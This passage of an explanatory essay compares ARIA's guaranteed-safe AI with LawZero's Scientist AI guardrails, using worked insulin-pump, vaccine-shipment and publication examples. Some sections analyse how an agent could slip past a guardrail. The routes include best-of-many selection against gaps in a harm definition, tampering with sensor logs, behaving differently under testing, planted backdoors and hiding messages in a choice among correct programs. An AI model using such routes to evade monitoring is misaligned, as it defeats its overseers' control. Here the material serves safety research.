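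### Proxies under pressure

Designers often replace a vague concept with something they can measure. For the chat assistant, they might count an answer as harmful if the patient goes to hospital within a day. This is a reasonable proxy in ordinary use, but if developers train the assistant to reduce the count, it can do so by telling patients to stay at home. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being reliable once it becomes a target. Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that a specification may have to be highly accurate if it is to constrain a system that plans or optimises well.

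Bengio and colleagues accept this in the July paper, writing that defining harm in a way that withstands optimisation would "arguably already solve the alignment problem" on its own. They reply that H need not be perfect in their design, since it affects only the guardrail and the safety analysis. The Predictor is never rewarded for avoiding H, so training gives it no incentive to look for harms that H leaves out.

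This reply works for the Predictor but not for an agent whose proposals the guardrail checks. Suppose 1% of the answers that pass are harmful in a way that H misses, and users like these answers best, perhaps because they tell users what they want to hear. An agent that drafts 1,000 passing answers and sends the most appealing one will send a harmful answer almost every time. Choosing the best of many filtered proposals is enough to exploit gaps in the definition, even if the agent doesn't know that the guardrail exists.

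Dalrymple and colleagues require that a system be able to satisfy a formal specification completely, which rules out scores that can grow without limit. This reduces the pressure to find ways around the measurement. A controller with a daily risk of 0.00085 has met the limit of 0.001 and gains nothing by making recorded lows even rarer, whereas an open-ended reward for fewer recorded lows would maintain that pressure. The requirement does not reduce pressure from the agent's other aims, such as pleasing users.

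An AI could also learn the specification from human choices through reward learning, which infers a numerical measure of what people want from their behaviour or ratings. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that most sources of such data fit several different measures, even with unlimited data. For example, if patients always follow the assistant's advice, we cannot tell from their behaviour whether they value their health or just trust the assistant. Bengio's distribution over interpretations at least represents this ambiguity, which a single learned measure would hide.

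### A definition based on causes

Philosophers and computer scientists have tried to define harm exactly. One of the 2024 paper's authors, Joseph Halpern, developed a causal definition with Sander Beckers and Hana Chockler, and the appendix to Dalrymple and colleagues gives a version of it. Every outcome gets a value between 0 and 1, and the designers set a default value for what is normal in the situation. An event causes harm if two conditions hold:

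- The outcome is worse than the default.
- Some alternative event would have led to a better outcome.

Suppose having no low is worth 1, a mild low 0.7 and a severe low 0.2, and the default is 0.9. The assistant answers the question about fasting, and the patient has a mild low. She would have had a severe low if it had stayed silent, and none if it had persuaded her to phone a nurse. The answer counts as harm because 0.7 is below 0.9 and phoning the nurse would have led to a better outcome. It would not count as harm if silence were the only alternative, or if the designers set the default at 0.6 on the grounds that people who fast without help usually do worse. The formula is exact, but the verdict depends on which alternatives the designers allow and what they regard as normal.

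Harm under this definition is also hard to measure. A clinical trial could find that 2% of patients who received the answer had a dangerous low, compared with 6% of patients who did not. It could not show how many of the 2% would have been fine without the answer. Any figure from 0% to 2% fits the results, because each patient is observed either with the answer or without it, never both. The 0.3% in the earlier table would therefore have to come from a theory of how each low arises.

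Dalrymple and colleagues call the definition an appealing starting point but say that applying it in a complex world model is, "to put it mildly, a challenge". The 2024 harm bounds work with any yes-or-no definition, so this one could be among the interpretations the posterior covers.

### Harm that happens and harm that gets recorded

Even a clear definition of harm can refer to the wrong thing. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* compares two theories about H. For the pump, H is 1 under the actual-harm theory when the patient has had dangerously low blood sugar, and under the recorded-harm theory when the pump's log shows it. The two theories agree about everything else.

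While the log is accurate, both theories give every observation the same probability, so the ratio between their posteriors doesn't change, however much data arrives. If the recorded-harm theory takes four fewer bits to state, it starts out 16 times as probable and stays that way. If the patient has a low that the log misses, the recorded-harm theory predicts the data correctly, because the data come from the log, and the actual-harm theory loses probability, perhaps a great deal. Learning from data therefore favours the wrong theory when the two disagree.

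Suppose an agent proposes recalibrating the sensor to read 20 mg/dL higher, which would hide most lows from the log and lead the pump to give too much insulin. The chance of a low in the log is 0.1%, and the chance of an actual low is 5%. If these are the only two theories, the actual-harm theory has a posterior of 1/17, or about 6%. A cautious set with α = 0.1 excludes this theory and gives a bound of 0.1%. With α = 0.05, the set includes both theories and gives a bound of 5%.

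The paper proves a similar general result. As α approaches zero, the cautious set contains both theories for as long as the log has not failed, with probability approaching 1. If the true theory counts tampering with the record as harm, the guardrail could then block the first attempt, whenever it comes. This is one of the most attractive results in the paper because it needs no data about tampering.

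But it protects only against actions that the guardrail checks. A sensor can drift on its own, and once a few real lows are missing from the log, the actual-harm theory may drop out of the cautious set. The guardrail might then allow a harmful recalibration that it would have blocked a week earlier.

Independent records help distinguish the two theories. In the July 2026 design, a statement about the patient's blood sugar has to fit finger-prick tests, laboratory results and reported symptoms as well as the log. A network that took "her blood sugar was low" to mean "the log shows a low" would predict the other records badly whenever they disagreed with the log. Bengio and colleagues argue more generally that a mistaken meaning should not fit all the related evidence. The argument is stronger for blood sugar than for advice, where the only record of harm may be what the patient told the assistant.

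### Letting the AI draft and people choose

Scientist AI could also work on the specification before anyone runs the system. It would translate a description of harm into several formal drafts, search for cases that the drafts classify differently, and ask people to decide them. Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI to help by suggesting specifications, criticising them and generating cases where two candidates differ. The result would be a Level 5 specification if people audited every part.

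One draft definition of "dangerous low" might count any glucose reading below 54 mg/dL, while another counts at least 15 minutes below 70. The search would produce a patient at 52 for five minutes, who has a dangerous low only under the first draft, and a patient at 60 for 40 minutes, who has one only under the second. Doctors can judge these two patients much more easily than they can judge the formulas in the abstract. Ten such questions would be enough to narrow 1,000 drafts to one if each answer ruled out half of the remaining drafts.

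Searching for disagreements between drafts cannot find what all of them leave out. A controller that never gives insulin would satisfy both drafts, but the patient would die of high blood sugar. The search should therefore also look for the worst controller that each draft allows and show it to the doctors. Here, a single example would reveal that nobody had mentioned high blood sugar.

Translating ordinary language into formulas can also introduce errors. For mathematics, Dalrymple and colleagues describe a training loop in which one model translates theorems into a formal language and another tries to prove them. If the second model succeeds and the formal theorem is as useful in other proofs as the original, the translation counts as correct and becomes training data. In 2024 they wrote that such translation models existed but had to improve before the loop could start.

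A safety specification has no comparable test. A verifier can easily prove that blood sugar never falls below zero, but the proof doesn't show whether the formula matches what the doctors intended. Translating the formula back into words and comparing the two versions would catch some mistakes, such as a missing clause. But if the AI translates each clause correctly 95% of the time and errors are independent, it has only about a 36% chance of getting every clause right in a 20-clause specification. People would have to check each clause, so auditing the specification matters more than drafting it.

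Scientist AI would have one advantage over an ordinary language model in this job. Developers usually train language models partly on human approval, which could favour drafts that reviewers like over ones that match what they meant. A Predictor trained as LawZero proposes would instead estimate the probability that each draft captures the intended meaning, so designers could concentrate on the doubtful ones. No experiment has yet compared the two.

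Someone also has to decide who gets to define harm. Dalrymple's programme has funded six teams to connect specifications and verification with social values and law. Markus Brill's team at the University of Warwick studies how to combine people's safety preferences. Aviv Ovadya's team at the AI & Democracy Foundation works on specifications produced through public deliberation, and Cullen O'Keefe's team at the Institute for Law & AI studies AI that follows the law.

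Combining judgements is harder than it sounds. Suppose a panel of three agrees that advice is harmful if it caused a low and the low was serious. The panel then considers one case.

| | Did the advice cause the low? | Was the low serious? | Was the advice harmful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First member | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second member | Yes | No | No |
| Third member | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

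A majority of the panel accepts each part of the definition, but a different majority rejects the conclusion that the advice is harmful. If the designers turn the votes on the two parts into a formula, the verifier will count the advice as harmful, whereas Scientist AI will count it as harmless if it learns to predict the panel's overall verdicts.

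## Using one AI's model to certify another AI

A verifier can prove that a controller is safe in a model, but not that the model is right. If an AI wrote the model, the certificate depends on that AI. Suppose Scientist AI supplies a model of the pump patient, and a verifier proves that, in this model, the controller causes a dangerous low on fewer than one day in a million. The operators still need to know how likely the model is to omit something important. If they ask Scientist AI, the answer comes from the same network that wrote the model. A network that never learned about exercise will leave it out of the model, and will also give no specific warning about the model on afternoons when the patient runs. At best, it can report how often similar models have turned out to be incomplete.

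A second AI could check the first, but then somebody has to certify the second one. The chain of checks has to end in something people trust for other reasons, which ARIA's plan calls a root of trust.

### Where each design places its trust

In Dalrymple's plan, the chain of trust ends at the audited world model and the small proof checker described earlier. Any AI can do the work in between, because the plan relies on certifying algorithms, which return each answer with enough evidence for a much simpler program to confirm it. For example, an algorithm that reports that 8,051 is not prime can also return its factors, 83 and 97. Anyone can check the answer by multiplying them, regardless of how the algorithm found them.

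Dalrymple is not sure that AI systems will be able to find such proofs for real machines, so the plan also explores a weaker kind of certificate, a record of a randomised calculation that estimates the probability of harm. The checker confirms that every step followed the rules and that the random numbers came from a verifiable public source, which prevents anyone from picking a favourable run. However, if the method is correct only in the limit, a valid record does not show that the calculation ran long enough.

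Scientist AI cannot rely on an audited model in the same way. A specialist who checks one equation an hour would need about eight weeks for 300 equations and 500 years for a million. The complete causal models in LawZero's July 2026 paper have an equation for every statement in the language, so no audit could finish. Trust therefore depends on the training method instead. Bengio said in his interview with 80,000 Hours that safety would follow from honesty, which reduces the problem to training an honest system.

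| What could go wrong | ARIA's gatekeeper | Scientist AI as a guardrail |
|---|---|---|
| The description of the world omits a danger | Human auditors have to notice | The data and the training method have to bring it out |
| The reasoning contains an error | A small, verified program rejects the proof | Training has to make the estimates accurate |
| The AI that did the work has goals of its own | It cannot get a false proof past the checker, but it could slant the model it drafts | Training has to keep the network from acquiring goals |

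ARIA's design is stronger against faulty reasoning. But it relies on the people who check the AI's work, rather than on an AI, to catch a missing danger, so that protection depends heavily on the quality of their audit.

### Audits, readable theories and tests

An auditor can compare each equation in a model with the literature, but that doesn't show what the model omits. Auditors will probably also need help from AI. In Dalrymple's plan, AI "copilots" develop the models under specialists' supervision, and AI systems discuss parts of a model with people, or possibly with each other, as in code review. If the AI that drafted the model also explains it to the auditors, its explanation will probably leave out any danger that the draft left out.

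Dalrymple adds that even a fully transparent model has parameters that can carry an unnoticed bias. He is thinking of subjects such as crime, but a medical model can have the same problem. If the pump's estimate of insulin sensitivity came mostly from young men, a reader could not tell this from the number in the file.

To catch what the audit misses, the plan has software compare incoming data with the model at run time, especially with the assumptions behind the proof. Suppose the proof assumes that two units of insulin lower blood sugar by at most 100 mg/dL. If the sensor shows a drop of 110 from a safe starting level, the operators can switch to the backup controller before anyone is hurt. The monitor is much less useful if the first sign of the missing mechanism is a drop of 200.

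Auditors could also read the AI's own theories if, as Bengio proposed in 2024, training favoured theories that can be converted into ordinary language and back. If a whole theory cannot be converted, he suggested, at least its concepts should have meanings that people can understand. He mentions chemistry, where exact quantum calculations are feasible only for a few atoms, so scientists use approximations fitted to larger-scale data. Some of these are purely numerical relationships between variables with clear names. Auditors could understand the variables in such a theory but would have to trust the numerical relationships between them.

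The conversion test can also miss a mistranslation if the network that wrote the theory translates in both directions. Suppose a variable means "the log shows a low", but the network translates it as "the patient has a low" and then translates that phrase back into the same variable. The theory would pass the test, but the reader would misunderstand it. A separately trained translator would be more likely to reveal the mistake.

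Developers can also test the AI against established science, but a network can learn published results without being reliable beyond them. Results obtained after the training data ends make a better test because the network cannot have copied them, though they cover only the questions that scientists thought to ask. Dalrymple and colleagues also point out that a system might recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, and that someone could plant a backdoor that is cryptographically hard to find without knowing its trigger.

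### What a second model adds

Another option is to have two models check every action and block it if either predicts harm. If each model misses 1% of hazards, the share that both miss depends on how much their mistakes overlap.

| Share of the first model's misses that the second also misses | Hazards that both miss |
|---|---|
| 1% (independent mistakes) | 0.01% |
| 10% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.5% |
| 100% | 1% |

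If each model misses 1% of hazards and their mistakes are independent, adding the second model makes the system a hundred times safer. If the second model misses half of the hazards the first one misses, the system is only twice as safe. Testing each model separately cannot distinguish these cases, because each model misses 1% of hazards in both. Developers have to test both models on the same hazards and count the hazards that both miss. With 1,000 hazards, they should find about five joint misses if the overlap is 50%, and most likely none if the mistakes are independent. To show with 95% confidence that the joint miss rate is no more than 0.01%, they would need to test about 30,000 hazards and find no joint misses.

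This test probably understates the overlap. Developers can test only hazards they know about, and both models' training data may have covered those. The models are most likely to fail together on hazards that nobody has described.

Dalrymple and colleagues' example of redundant components requires the components to be independent, and AI systems often aren't, because developers train different models on much of the same text. The overlap is greater in ARIA's plan, which adapts copies of one frontier model for several jobs, including drafting the world model and controlling the machine. Both copies could inherit an error from the original, so the controller might act on a mistake that the world model fails to expose. Only the human audit and real measurements add information from a different source.

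Better training can increase the overlap between the errors of two LawZero Predictors. Predictors with the same prior and the same data have the same target, the exact posterior. If their training starts from different random weights, one may find a theory that the other has missed, and their disagreement is a useful warning. But if the data support the wrong conclusion, both approach that conclusion as they improve, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Developers would do better to train them on different evidence, for instance one mainly on patient records and the other mainly on laboratory physiology. Bengio and colleagues state their guarantee for a single Predictor and leave deployments with several interacting Predictors to future work.

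### A theorem about the training process

LawZero's 2026 theorem approaches the regress differently, by bounding the probability of a dangerous Predictor without using another AI to certify it. The bound is C × R, where R measures how common dangerous networks are before training and C measures how much training can increase their share.

The theorem holds for any finite C, so whether the limit is useful depends on how large R and C are. If R is one in a billion and C is a billion, the limit is 100%, which guarantees nothing. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the result is "algebraic" once the requirement on C is granted.

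They also suggest comparing networks with similar training error to see whether signals available to the training process, such as gradients or the curvature of the loss, predict which networks are dangerous. If these signals predict danger well, C might be large, because training could be favouring dangerous networks by accident.

This check has the same circularity, because whether a Predictor counts as dangerous depends on the exact posterior, which the Predictor is supposed to approximate. Researchers would need that posterior to identify the dangerous networks in the test. They could calculate it for a problem as small as the exploding bandit, which has 1,024 theories. For a real patient, they would have to use a substitute measure of danger and hope that it behaves the same way.

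For the theorem, Bengio and colleagues also assume that nobody has designed the prior or selected the data to steer the posterior towards a harmful result. They consider such steering difficult to do deliberately and very unlikely to happen by accident, but they do not analyse such attacks. Operators would therefore need to trust the people who assembled the data and the software that separates facts from claims.

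The theorem thus restates the regress as a set of assumptions about training. This is still progress, because people write the training code and can read it, rerun it and experiment with it on small networks, which they cannot do with a finished network's billions of weights. But the most important assumptions are about how large networks behave during training, and reading the code does not show whether those assumptions hold.

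The theorem also addresses a narrower set of risks than a certificate must, since it excludes isolated honest mistakes and agentic systems built on the Predictor. A Predictor could satisfy every condition of the theorem and still poorly estimate what another company's controller will do to a patient.

### When one network proposes and vetoes

Bengio's 2024 design protected against some of these errors more simply, by using one network both to propose actions and to reject unsafe ones. He argued that a theory the network lacked for one task would also be missing for the other.

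This assumes that the network is consistent across the two tasks. An exact posterior would be, but a trained network approximates each answer from a different input. It could take exercise into account when proposing a dose but neglect it when looking for dangers, as a language model can contradict itself when a user rephrases a question. Developers would have to check whether the theories that influence the proposals also appear in the search for harm.

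The protection weakens much more if the controller is a separate AI. In the earlier example, the patient runs on 4% of afternoons, and a large dose carries a risk of 1 in 50 after a run and about 1 in 4,800 otherwise. We can compare two controllers paired with a guardrail that has no theory of exercise but has learned the correct average risk, 1 in 1,000.

| Controller | Large doses given after a run | Actual risk per large dose | Guardrail's estimate |
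|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the same network, with no theory of exercise | 4% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Trained separately, and has learned that insulin works better after a run | 80% | 1 in 62 | 1 in 1,000 |

The second controller does not have to be hostile. Its developers may have rewarded it for lowering average blood sugar with as little insulin as possible, and a unit of insulin lowers blood sugar more after a run. The guardrail's estimate was accurate for the doses in its data, but this controller chooses its doses differently, and the actual risk is 16 times higher.

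The controller is now usually a separate system. LawZero's July design allows for this. Iulian Serban, who leads research and development there, recommends using Scientist AI to monitor frontier AI systems by analysing their actions, responses and history. Bengio's 2024 argument doesn't cover this use.

The controller's dosing history could partly make up for this. If a controller gives most of its large doses on a few afternoons, a good Bayesian guardrail should treat the pattern as evidence that those afternoons are unusual. It could then give more weight to theories in which the risk on those afternoons is different, or ask the patient what she was doing. This works only if the guardrail can come up with a suitable theory and sees enough of the controller's choices before someone is harmed. Keeping a guardrail's estimates reliable when an agent seeks out errors in them remains an open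 problem.

### How capable the guardrail has to be

Bengio wants the guardrail to be "at least as smart as the AI agent" it monitors, according to TRT World's report on LawZero's launch. A less capable guardrail might fail to predict a consequence that the agent predicted. He planned to demonstrate the method and then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training at the scale of the leading models. On this view, each new generation of agents would need a guardrail of comparable ability, which would be expensive.

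Research on guaranteed-safe AI starts from the observation that checking a proof is far easier than finding one. The earlier model of the patient had 8,000 states, 288 steps a day and 40 possible next levels of blood sugar, so calculating the risk of a given controller over a day takes about 92 million multiplications, about a second's work on a laptop. The calculation takes the same amount of work whether the controller is a simple rule or a network that nobody understands.

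For larger models, this calculation becomes impossible. With 20 variables that each have 20 levels, there are about 10²⁶ states. An AI would then have to find a shortcut, such as a formula with these properties:

- Its value is never negative, and it is at least 1 whenever the patient has a dangerous low.
- Its average value never rises from one step to the next while the controller is running.

By Ville's inequality, which also supports the harm bounds, the chance of a low is then at most the formula's starting value. If the formula starts at 0.0005, the risk is at most 1 in 2,000. Finding the formula might take a very capable AI, but a small program can check a written proof that the formula has both properties. Dalrymple lists formulas of this kind among possible certificates.

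The two views are compatible because they apply to different tasks. A proof checker needs no information about exercise because the model already specifies what can happen to the patient. But whoever wrote the model had to know about exercise, and no simple program can check that a model is complete. Bengio's requirement applies to writing the model, or to a guardrail that estimates harm without a fixed model. In guaranteed-safe AI, a weak program can supervise a strong agent only after somebody has written a model that covers what the agent can do.

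A weaker guardrail could also be safe if it blocked everything it could not evaluate. If it understood 70% of an agent's proposals, it would block the other 30%, and people would have to decide whether the agent was still worth using. This works only if the guardrail recognises which proposals it cannot evaluate. If it lacks a relevant theory, a dangerous proposal can look ordinary, and the guardrail then reports a low risk instead of an uncertain one.

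### Eliciting what a model knows

The guardrail could be less capable if it had access to everything the agent had learned. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described the difficulty of getting such access in a 2021 report for the Alignment Research Center. They called the problem eliciting latent knowledge, where latent knowledge is information that a model uses internally but that may not appear in its answers.

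Suppose a network predicts the pump's readings so well that it must somehow represent whether the insulin tube is kinked, even though its training data never mention kinks. Developers could teach it to answer "Is the tube kinked?" with examples that a nurse has labelled. The network could learn to report its own estimate or to predict what the nurse would say. Both methods give the same answers as long as the nurse is right, but they differ when the nurse would be fooled, which is when the operators most need the network's own estimate.

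*Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025) traces the problem to how probabilistic models usually acquire their variables. People can ask such a model only about variables for which it has seen examples. In Scientist AI, a sentence names each variable, and Bengio expects the network to generalise to new sentences, as language models already do. Because the training data separate facts from claims, the operators can ask about the tube itself instead of what a nurse would say about it.

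In the July paper, the Explainer's proposed statements provide a further check. If they sound reasonable but do not support the conclusion, the Predictor will give them inconsistent probabilities, which training penalises.

Bengio does not claim that this fully solves the problem, but he thinks a guardrail needs only a system that is reliable when confident, even if it sometimes withholds knowledge. He imagines the network sorting statements into true, false and unknown. Whether a dose will cause a low is not settled in advance, so he replaces that statement with one about probability, such as "the posterior probability that this dose causes a low is below 1 in 10,000". This new statement is either true or false, given the data and the prior. The guardrail allows the dose only if the network confidently answers "true".

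Under this rule, withheld knowledge makes the system less useful but does not let a dangerous dose through. This is a sensible way to reduce the problem, but if the network answered "unknown" for 5% of doses, the pump would fall back on its default about 14 times a day, which could harm the patient by delivering too little insulin.

The confident answers also have to be right often enough. Even if training makes wrong but confident answers rare, some will remain. If one answer in 100,000 wrongly cleared a dose, a patient who receives 288 doses a day would get a wrongly cleared dose about once a year. Across 10,000 patients, there would be about 29 a day. Most of these doses might do no harm, but a medical regulator would want to know how many were harmful.

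Information that the network cannot put into words is harder to deal with. Bengio and colleagues accept that it could exist and that the problem of latent knowledge is "not fully resolved". They argue that a hidden process steering towards serious harm would have to appear in the explanations or produce a long series of coordinated errors. Claiming that such errors are rare again means claiming that C × R is small, so their argument is only as strong as the assumptions about training.

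An audience member asked Bengio which part of the programme might prove hardest. He named the meaning of the hidden variables, which could drift away from what the sentences mean to people. He has arguments that this should not happen but said he could not completely rule it out. He suggested testing whether the variables' meanings match an ordinary language model's interpretation of them. This would use a system that learned by imitating people to check one designed to avoid imitation. The test is reasonable for a phrase like "the tube has a kink", which people use consistently, but it would be much less informative about a mechanism that Scientist AI had discovered and nobody had yet described.

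## Engineered systems and open-world questions

A learned model is most valuable where no other model exists. Engineers already have equations for much of what can go wrong with a refrigerated vaccine shipment, and the rules of a programming language supply most of the world model for a program written in it. No such equations exist for whether publishing a laboratory's result could lead to mass harm, so a learned model would have to supply nearly all of the world model.

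### A vaccine shipment

ARIA (2024) offered £5.4 million to ten teams in its call for applications of safeguarded AI in safety-critical fields. It planned a second phase of £8.4 million but cancelled it when it turned to cybersecurity. One application project, Safeguarded AI for Logistics and Supply Chain Management (SAILS), brings together HASH, a software start-up, and computer scientists at the University of Oxford.

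Many medicines spoil outside a narrow temperature range, often 2–8 °C. Currently, a device in the box logs the temperature, and staff assess afterwards whether a batch that left the range is still usable. HASH's *Towards Self-healing Supply Chains* proposes an AI controller that predicts when a shipment will leave the range and prevents this by rerouting it or pausing it in cold storage. HASH cites an estimate that Europe wastes €4 billion worth of vaccines a year in the cold chain.

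Dei Vilkinsons, HASH's chief executive, describes the necessary model in a post for the research lab Ink & Switch. Its state includes the batch's location, temperature history and remaining shelf life, the weather, and the demand and stock at the destination. He would write the dynamics as a Petri net, a diagram in which events move tokens between places. Here the tokens are batches and the places are conditions such as "at customs" or "in quarantine". In the version HASH uses, each token also carries quantities such as temperature, which change continuously and partly at random.

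A verifier can then work out which arrangements of tokens are possible. If the only way out of quarantine is through a quality assessment, no quarantined batch can reach a patient without one, whatever the controller does. This proof needs no learned probabilities, but it assumes that staff never bypass the system by carrying a box out themselves.

Other questions require numbers. Suppose the cooling unit fails at an airport where the air is 25 °C and the vaccine is at 5 °C. If tests of the box show that the temperature gap shrinks by 2.5% an hour, the vaccine reaches 8 °C after about six and a half hours. In air at 35 °C, it takes just over four hours. Customs normally takes two hours and the drive to the hospital another two, so the vaccine arrives in time unless customs holds it overnight.

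| Part of the model | What engineers already know | What a learned Bayesian model could add |
|---|---|---|
| How fast the box warms | Heat equations and packaging tests | Signs that this particular box insulates badly |
| How the vaccine degrades | Stability tests by the manufacturer | Little, unless the tests missed a condition |
| How long customs takes | Past clearance times | The chance that a new rule or a strike has changed them |
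| Demand at the hospital | Orders and stock | Early signs of an outbreak |
| What staff do | Written procedures | How often somebody leaves a box on a hot loading bay |

Customs delays show the benefit of considering several theories. Suppose officials held four of 200 earlier shipments overnight, then two of the next three. The overall rate is still only 3%. A Bayesian model could also consider the theory that a new inspection rule has taken effect, under which customs holds 40% of shipments. If that theory had a 2% probability before the recent holds, and the hold rate without the new rule is 2%, the theory's probability is now about 83%. The chance that customs holds the next box is therefore about 34%, which is a good reason to put the vaccine in cold storage first.

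A well-designed controller might not need this forecast for safety. Nora Ammann's essay *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes a black-box simplex architecture, in which an advanced controller runs the system while a simpler one stands by. The verifier checks only that the simpler controller could still bring the system back to safety, so the proof has to look just a few steps ahead. Suppose the air is 25 °C, a cold store is an hour from the airport, and customs returns boxes on request. A rule that retrieves the vaccine after five hours then protects it however long customs would have taken, and the forecast serves only to avoid unnecessary trips.

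If customs will not return the box, the last safe moment comes before it enters the customs hall, and safety again depends on the forecast. The engineers can call the customs office to find out whether it returns boxes, which would probably do more for the guarantee than a better posterior.

The specification needs work too. HASH lists four rules:

- The controller must never recommend an action that increases the risk of an excursion.
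- It must never deliver a batch that has failed or is awaiting assessment.
- It must always detect excursions correctly.
- When it redirects stock, it must meet overall business and patient needs.

No real sensor can satisfy the third rule. If 2% of shipments have an excursion and the logger misses one excursion in 500, about one delivery in 25,000 contains an unnoticed spoiled batch. Vilkinsons's post allows for this by certifying such rules only up to a small probability. The first rule forbids a faster route that raises the risk of an excursion from 1% to 2%, even though that route may be the better choice if a hospital has run out of vaccine.

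### What SAILS found

During 2025, the SAILS team held more than 100 interviews with over 80 supply-chain professionals at more than 40 biopharmaceutical companies. It built a library of supply-chain processes and translated them into mathematical models with Oxford and other ARIA-funded researchers. These processes include handling temperature excursions and deciding how much spare stock to keep (HASH, *Safeguarded AI for Supply Chains*, 2025). The Oxford group includes David Parker, who co-created PRISM, the modelling language that Delgrange would have language models write. HASH also generated synthetic data, because companies are reluctant to share their own, and released Petrinaut, an open-source library for building Petri nets.

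The team worked out six possible uses: temperature management, manufacturing recipes, supplier oversight, production planning, long-range capacity planning and response to disruption. HASH reports no certified controller in operation. It planned pilots with multinational companies for 2026 to test whether the most promising uses were feasible and safe.

Most interviewees did not want full automation in the near term. They wanted to check and change an AI's decisions before they took effect, and many repeated an AI's analysis by hand because they could not see its reasoning. A proof certificate might help, but only if planners also trust the world model.

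HASH found that access to usable data was the most consistent obstacle. Much of what planners know, such as why they overruled a forecast last spring, is also not in any database. Scientist AI could contribute information that ordinary process records cannot, because LawZero's design treats a planner's remark that a certain port slows down every August as a claim to be explained. The system could then weigh the remark against shipping records. A modeller could do the same by hand, though probably not for thousands of remarks.

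The guarantee also weakens as the planning horizon lengthens. For decisions about factories over five to ten years, HASH concedes that its approach can offer only probability estimates that depend on the assumptions. Over that period, a supply chain is close to an open-world problem, because demand depends on future diseases, competitors and laws.

### Software and hardware

Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of an AI that translates programs from C into Rust, a newer language that prevents many memory errors. The specification is that the Rust program behaves the same way as the original and lacks certain kinds of security flaw. The world model consists of the permitted inputs and a threat model, which states what an attacker can do.

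A C function that adds two 32-bit integers and halves the sum has about 18 quintillion possible input pairs, so testing them all at a billion pairs a second would take 585 years. A proof can cover every pair because the language rules define what each operation does. A small checker can confirm the proof whichever AI wrote it, so Scientist AI adds nothing to this step.

Scientist AI could help work out what programmers intended. For example, if a C function averages signed 32-bit integers and their sum is too large for 32 bits, C leaves the result undefined. A Rust version could return the true average or stop with an error, and proving it equivalent to the C program does not settle which is right. For rewriting old software, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that an AI infer the intended function from the code. Scientist AI could estimate the probability of each reading from manuals, tests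 and bug reports. But asking the function's users is often easier, so Scientist AI would be useful here but not usually necessary.

Threat models are a stronger case. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the hardware. The proofs covered only the programs. A system that searched for plausible theories of attack might suggest what a threat model leaves out, although a human expert or an ordinary language model could do the same. Engineers do not need calibrated probabilities to use these suggestions, because they can usually test whether an attack works.

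A correct program can also carry a hidden message if an untrusted AI has many correct versions to choose from. With 1,000 acceptable versions, the choice can convey about ten bits. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the solution is unique. The AI can then only give that solution or decline, which conveys at most one bit. Unique solutions are rare in programming, so she would also accept a limit on how much information the choice can carry.

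ARIA is spending £22 million on eight projects that test whether AI can produce proofs for software and hardware in everyday use, including code on millions of Android devices. It has reported no results yet. If the projects succeed, they will show that AI can find proofs at scale. They will provide little evidence about whether an AI can supply a trustworthy model of the world, because most of them should hardly need one.

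Correct software also leaves most physical risks in place. Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, gives the example of the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars in 2021. Engineers verified that its software was free of certain bugs, but they did not prove that the craft would land. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis that Dickson cites attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from about 50% to about 40%.

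### Should the laboratory publish?

Suppose a laboratory finds a cheaper way to make vaccines that could also help someone grow a dangerous virus. Before publishing, its researchers ask how likely someone is to use the result to kill more than 10,000 people within ten years. LawZero's Predictor can take this question as input as written, but a verifier would first need a state space, and nobody knows how to list the variables that matter.

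The laboratory could break the question into parts. In this invented example, each probability assumes that the conditions above it hold, and each could plausibly be off by a factor of three in either direction.

| Condition | Best estimate | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody who wants to cause mass harm notices the result | 5% | 1.7% to 15% |
| The method works outside the original laboratory | 20% | 6.7% to 60% |
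| That person obtains the skills and materials | 2% | 0.7% to 6% |
| Health authorities fail to contain the outbreak | 10% | 3.3% to 30% |
| All four | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 4 million to 1 in 600 |

Three new shipments were enough to change the estimate of customs delays, but the laboratory cannot publish its result repeatedly to measure how often disaster follows. Few comparable events have occurred, so the posterior stays close to the prior and mostly reflects how the system's designers weighted untested theories. A Bayesian model is still better than a guess because it can use evidence about separate parts of the problem, such as how often other laboratories reproduce similar methods. But its estimate is a considered opinion, and its plausible range would extend well above and below a threshold of 1 in 10,000.

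If a world model assigns no probabilities to people's behaviour, its worst case is that the harm happens, because the possible readers include someone able and willing to misuse the result. The laboratory could then never publish anything with a conceivable harmful use.

The 2024 paper's bound on confidence, (1 − ε)ⁿ, can fall quickly as the number of steps n grows. The table uses ε = 0.001, a one-in-a-thousand chance of a modelling error at each step.

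| Situation | Steps | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| A vaccine box over six hours, in five-minute steps | 72 | 93% |
| Any process with 1,000 steps | 1,000 | 37% |
| A published result over ten years, in one-day steps | 3,650 | 2.6% |

To keep the bound at 95% for ten years, the daily chance of an error would have to be below about 1 in 71,000. If the modellers switched from daily to hourly steps, the same bound would require an hourly error rate 24 times lower.

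As with the insulin pump, these numbers are lower bounds, and the true confidence could be much higher, especially if errors overlap. If the only possible flaw is a 0.001 probability that the model is wrong from the first day about a fact that never changes, the model has a 99.9% chance of being right for all ten years.

A more serious problem is that the laboratory cannot measure ε. The vaccine company can compare thousands of predicted temperatures with the logger's readings to estimate how often the model fails. It can also measure the box again every five minutes, verify the next short stretch and fall back on the cold store. The laboratory has no such fallback once it publishes a result, because nobody can withdraw knowledge from everyone who has read it.

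### Is the world too complex to model?

Dickson thinks most serious threats from AI resemble the laboratory's question more than the vaccine box. He argues that predicting precisely how a new virus would affect people would require simulating a human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one minimal cell with two billion atoms. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, nearly all far more complex. The starting data would be just as hard to collect, since mapping about a millionth of a human brain produced 1.4 petabytes. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds similarly likens the biological modelling required by some proposals to a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He likes verified software but does not consider it a substitute for other work on AI safety.

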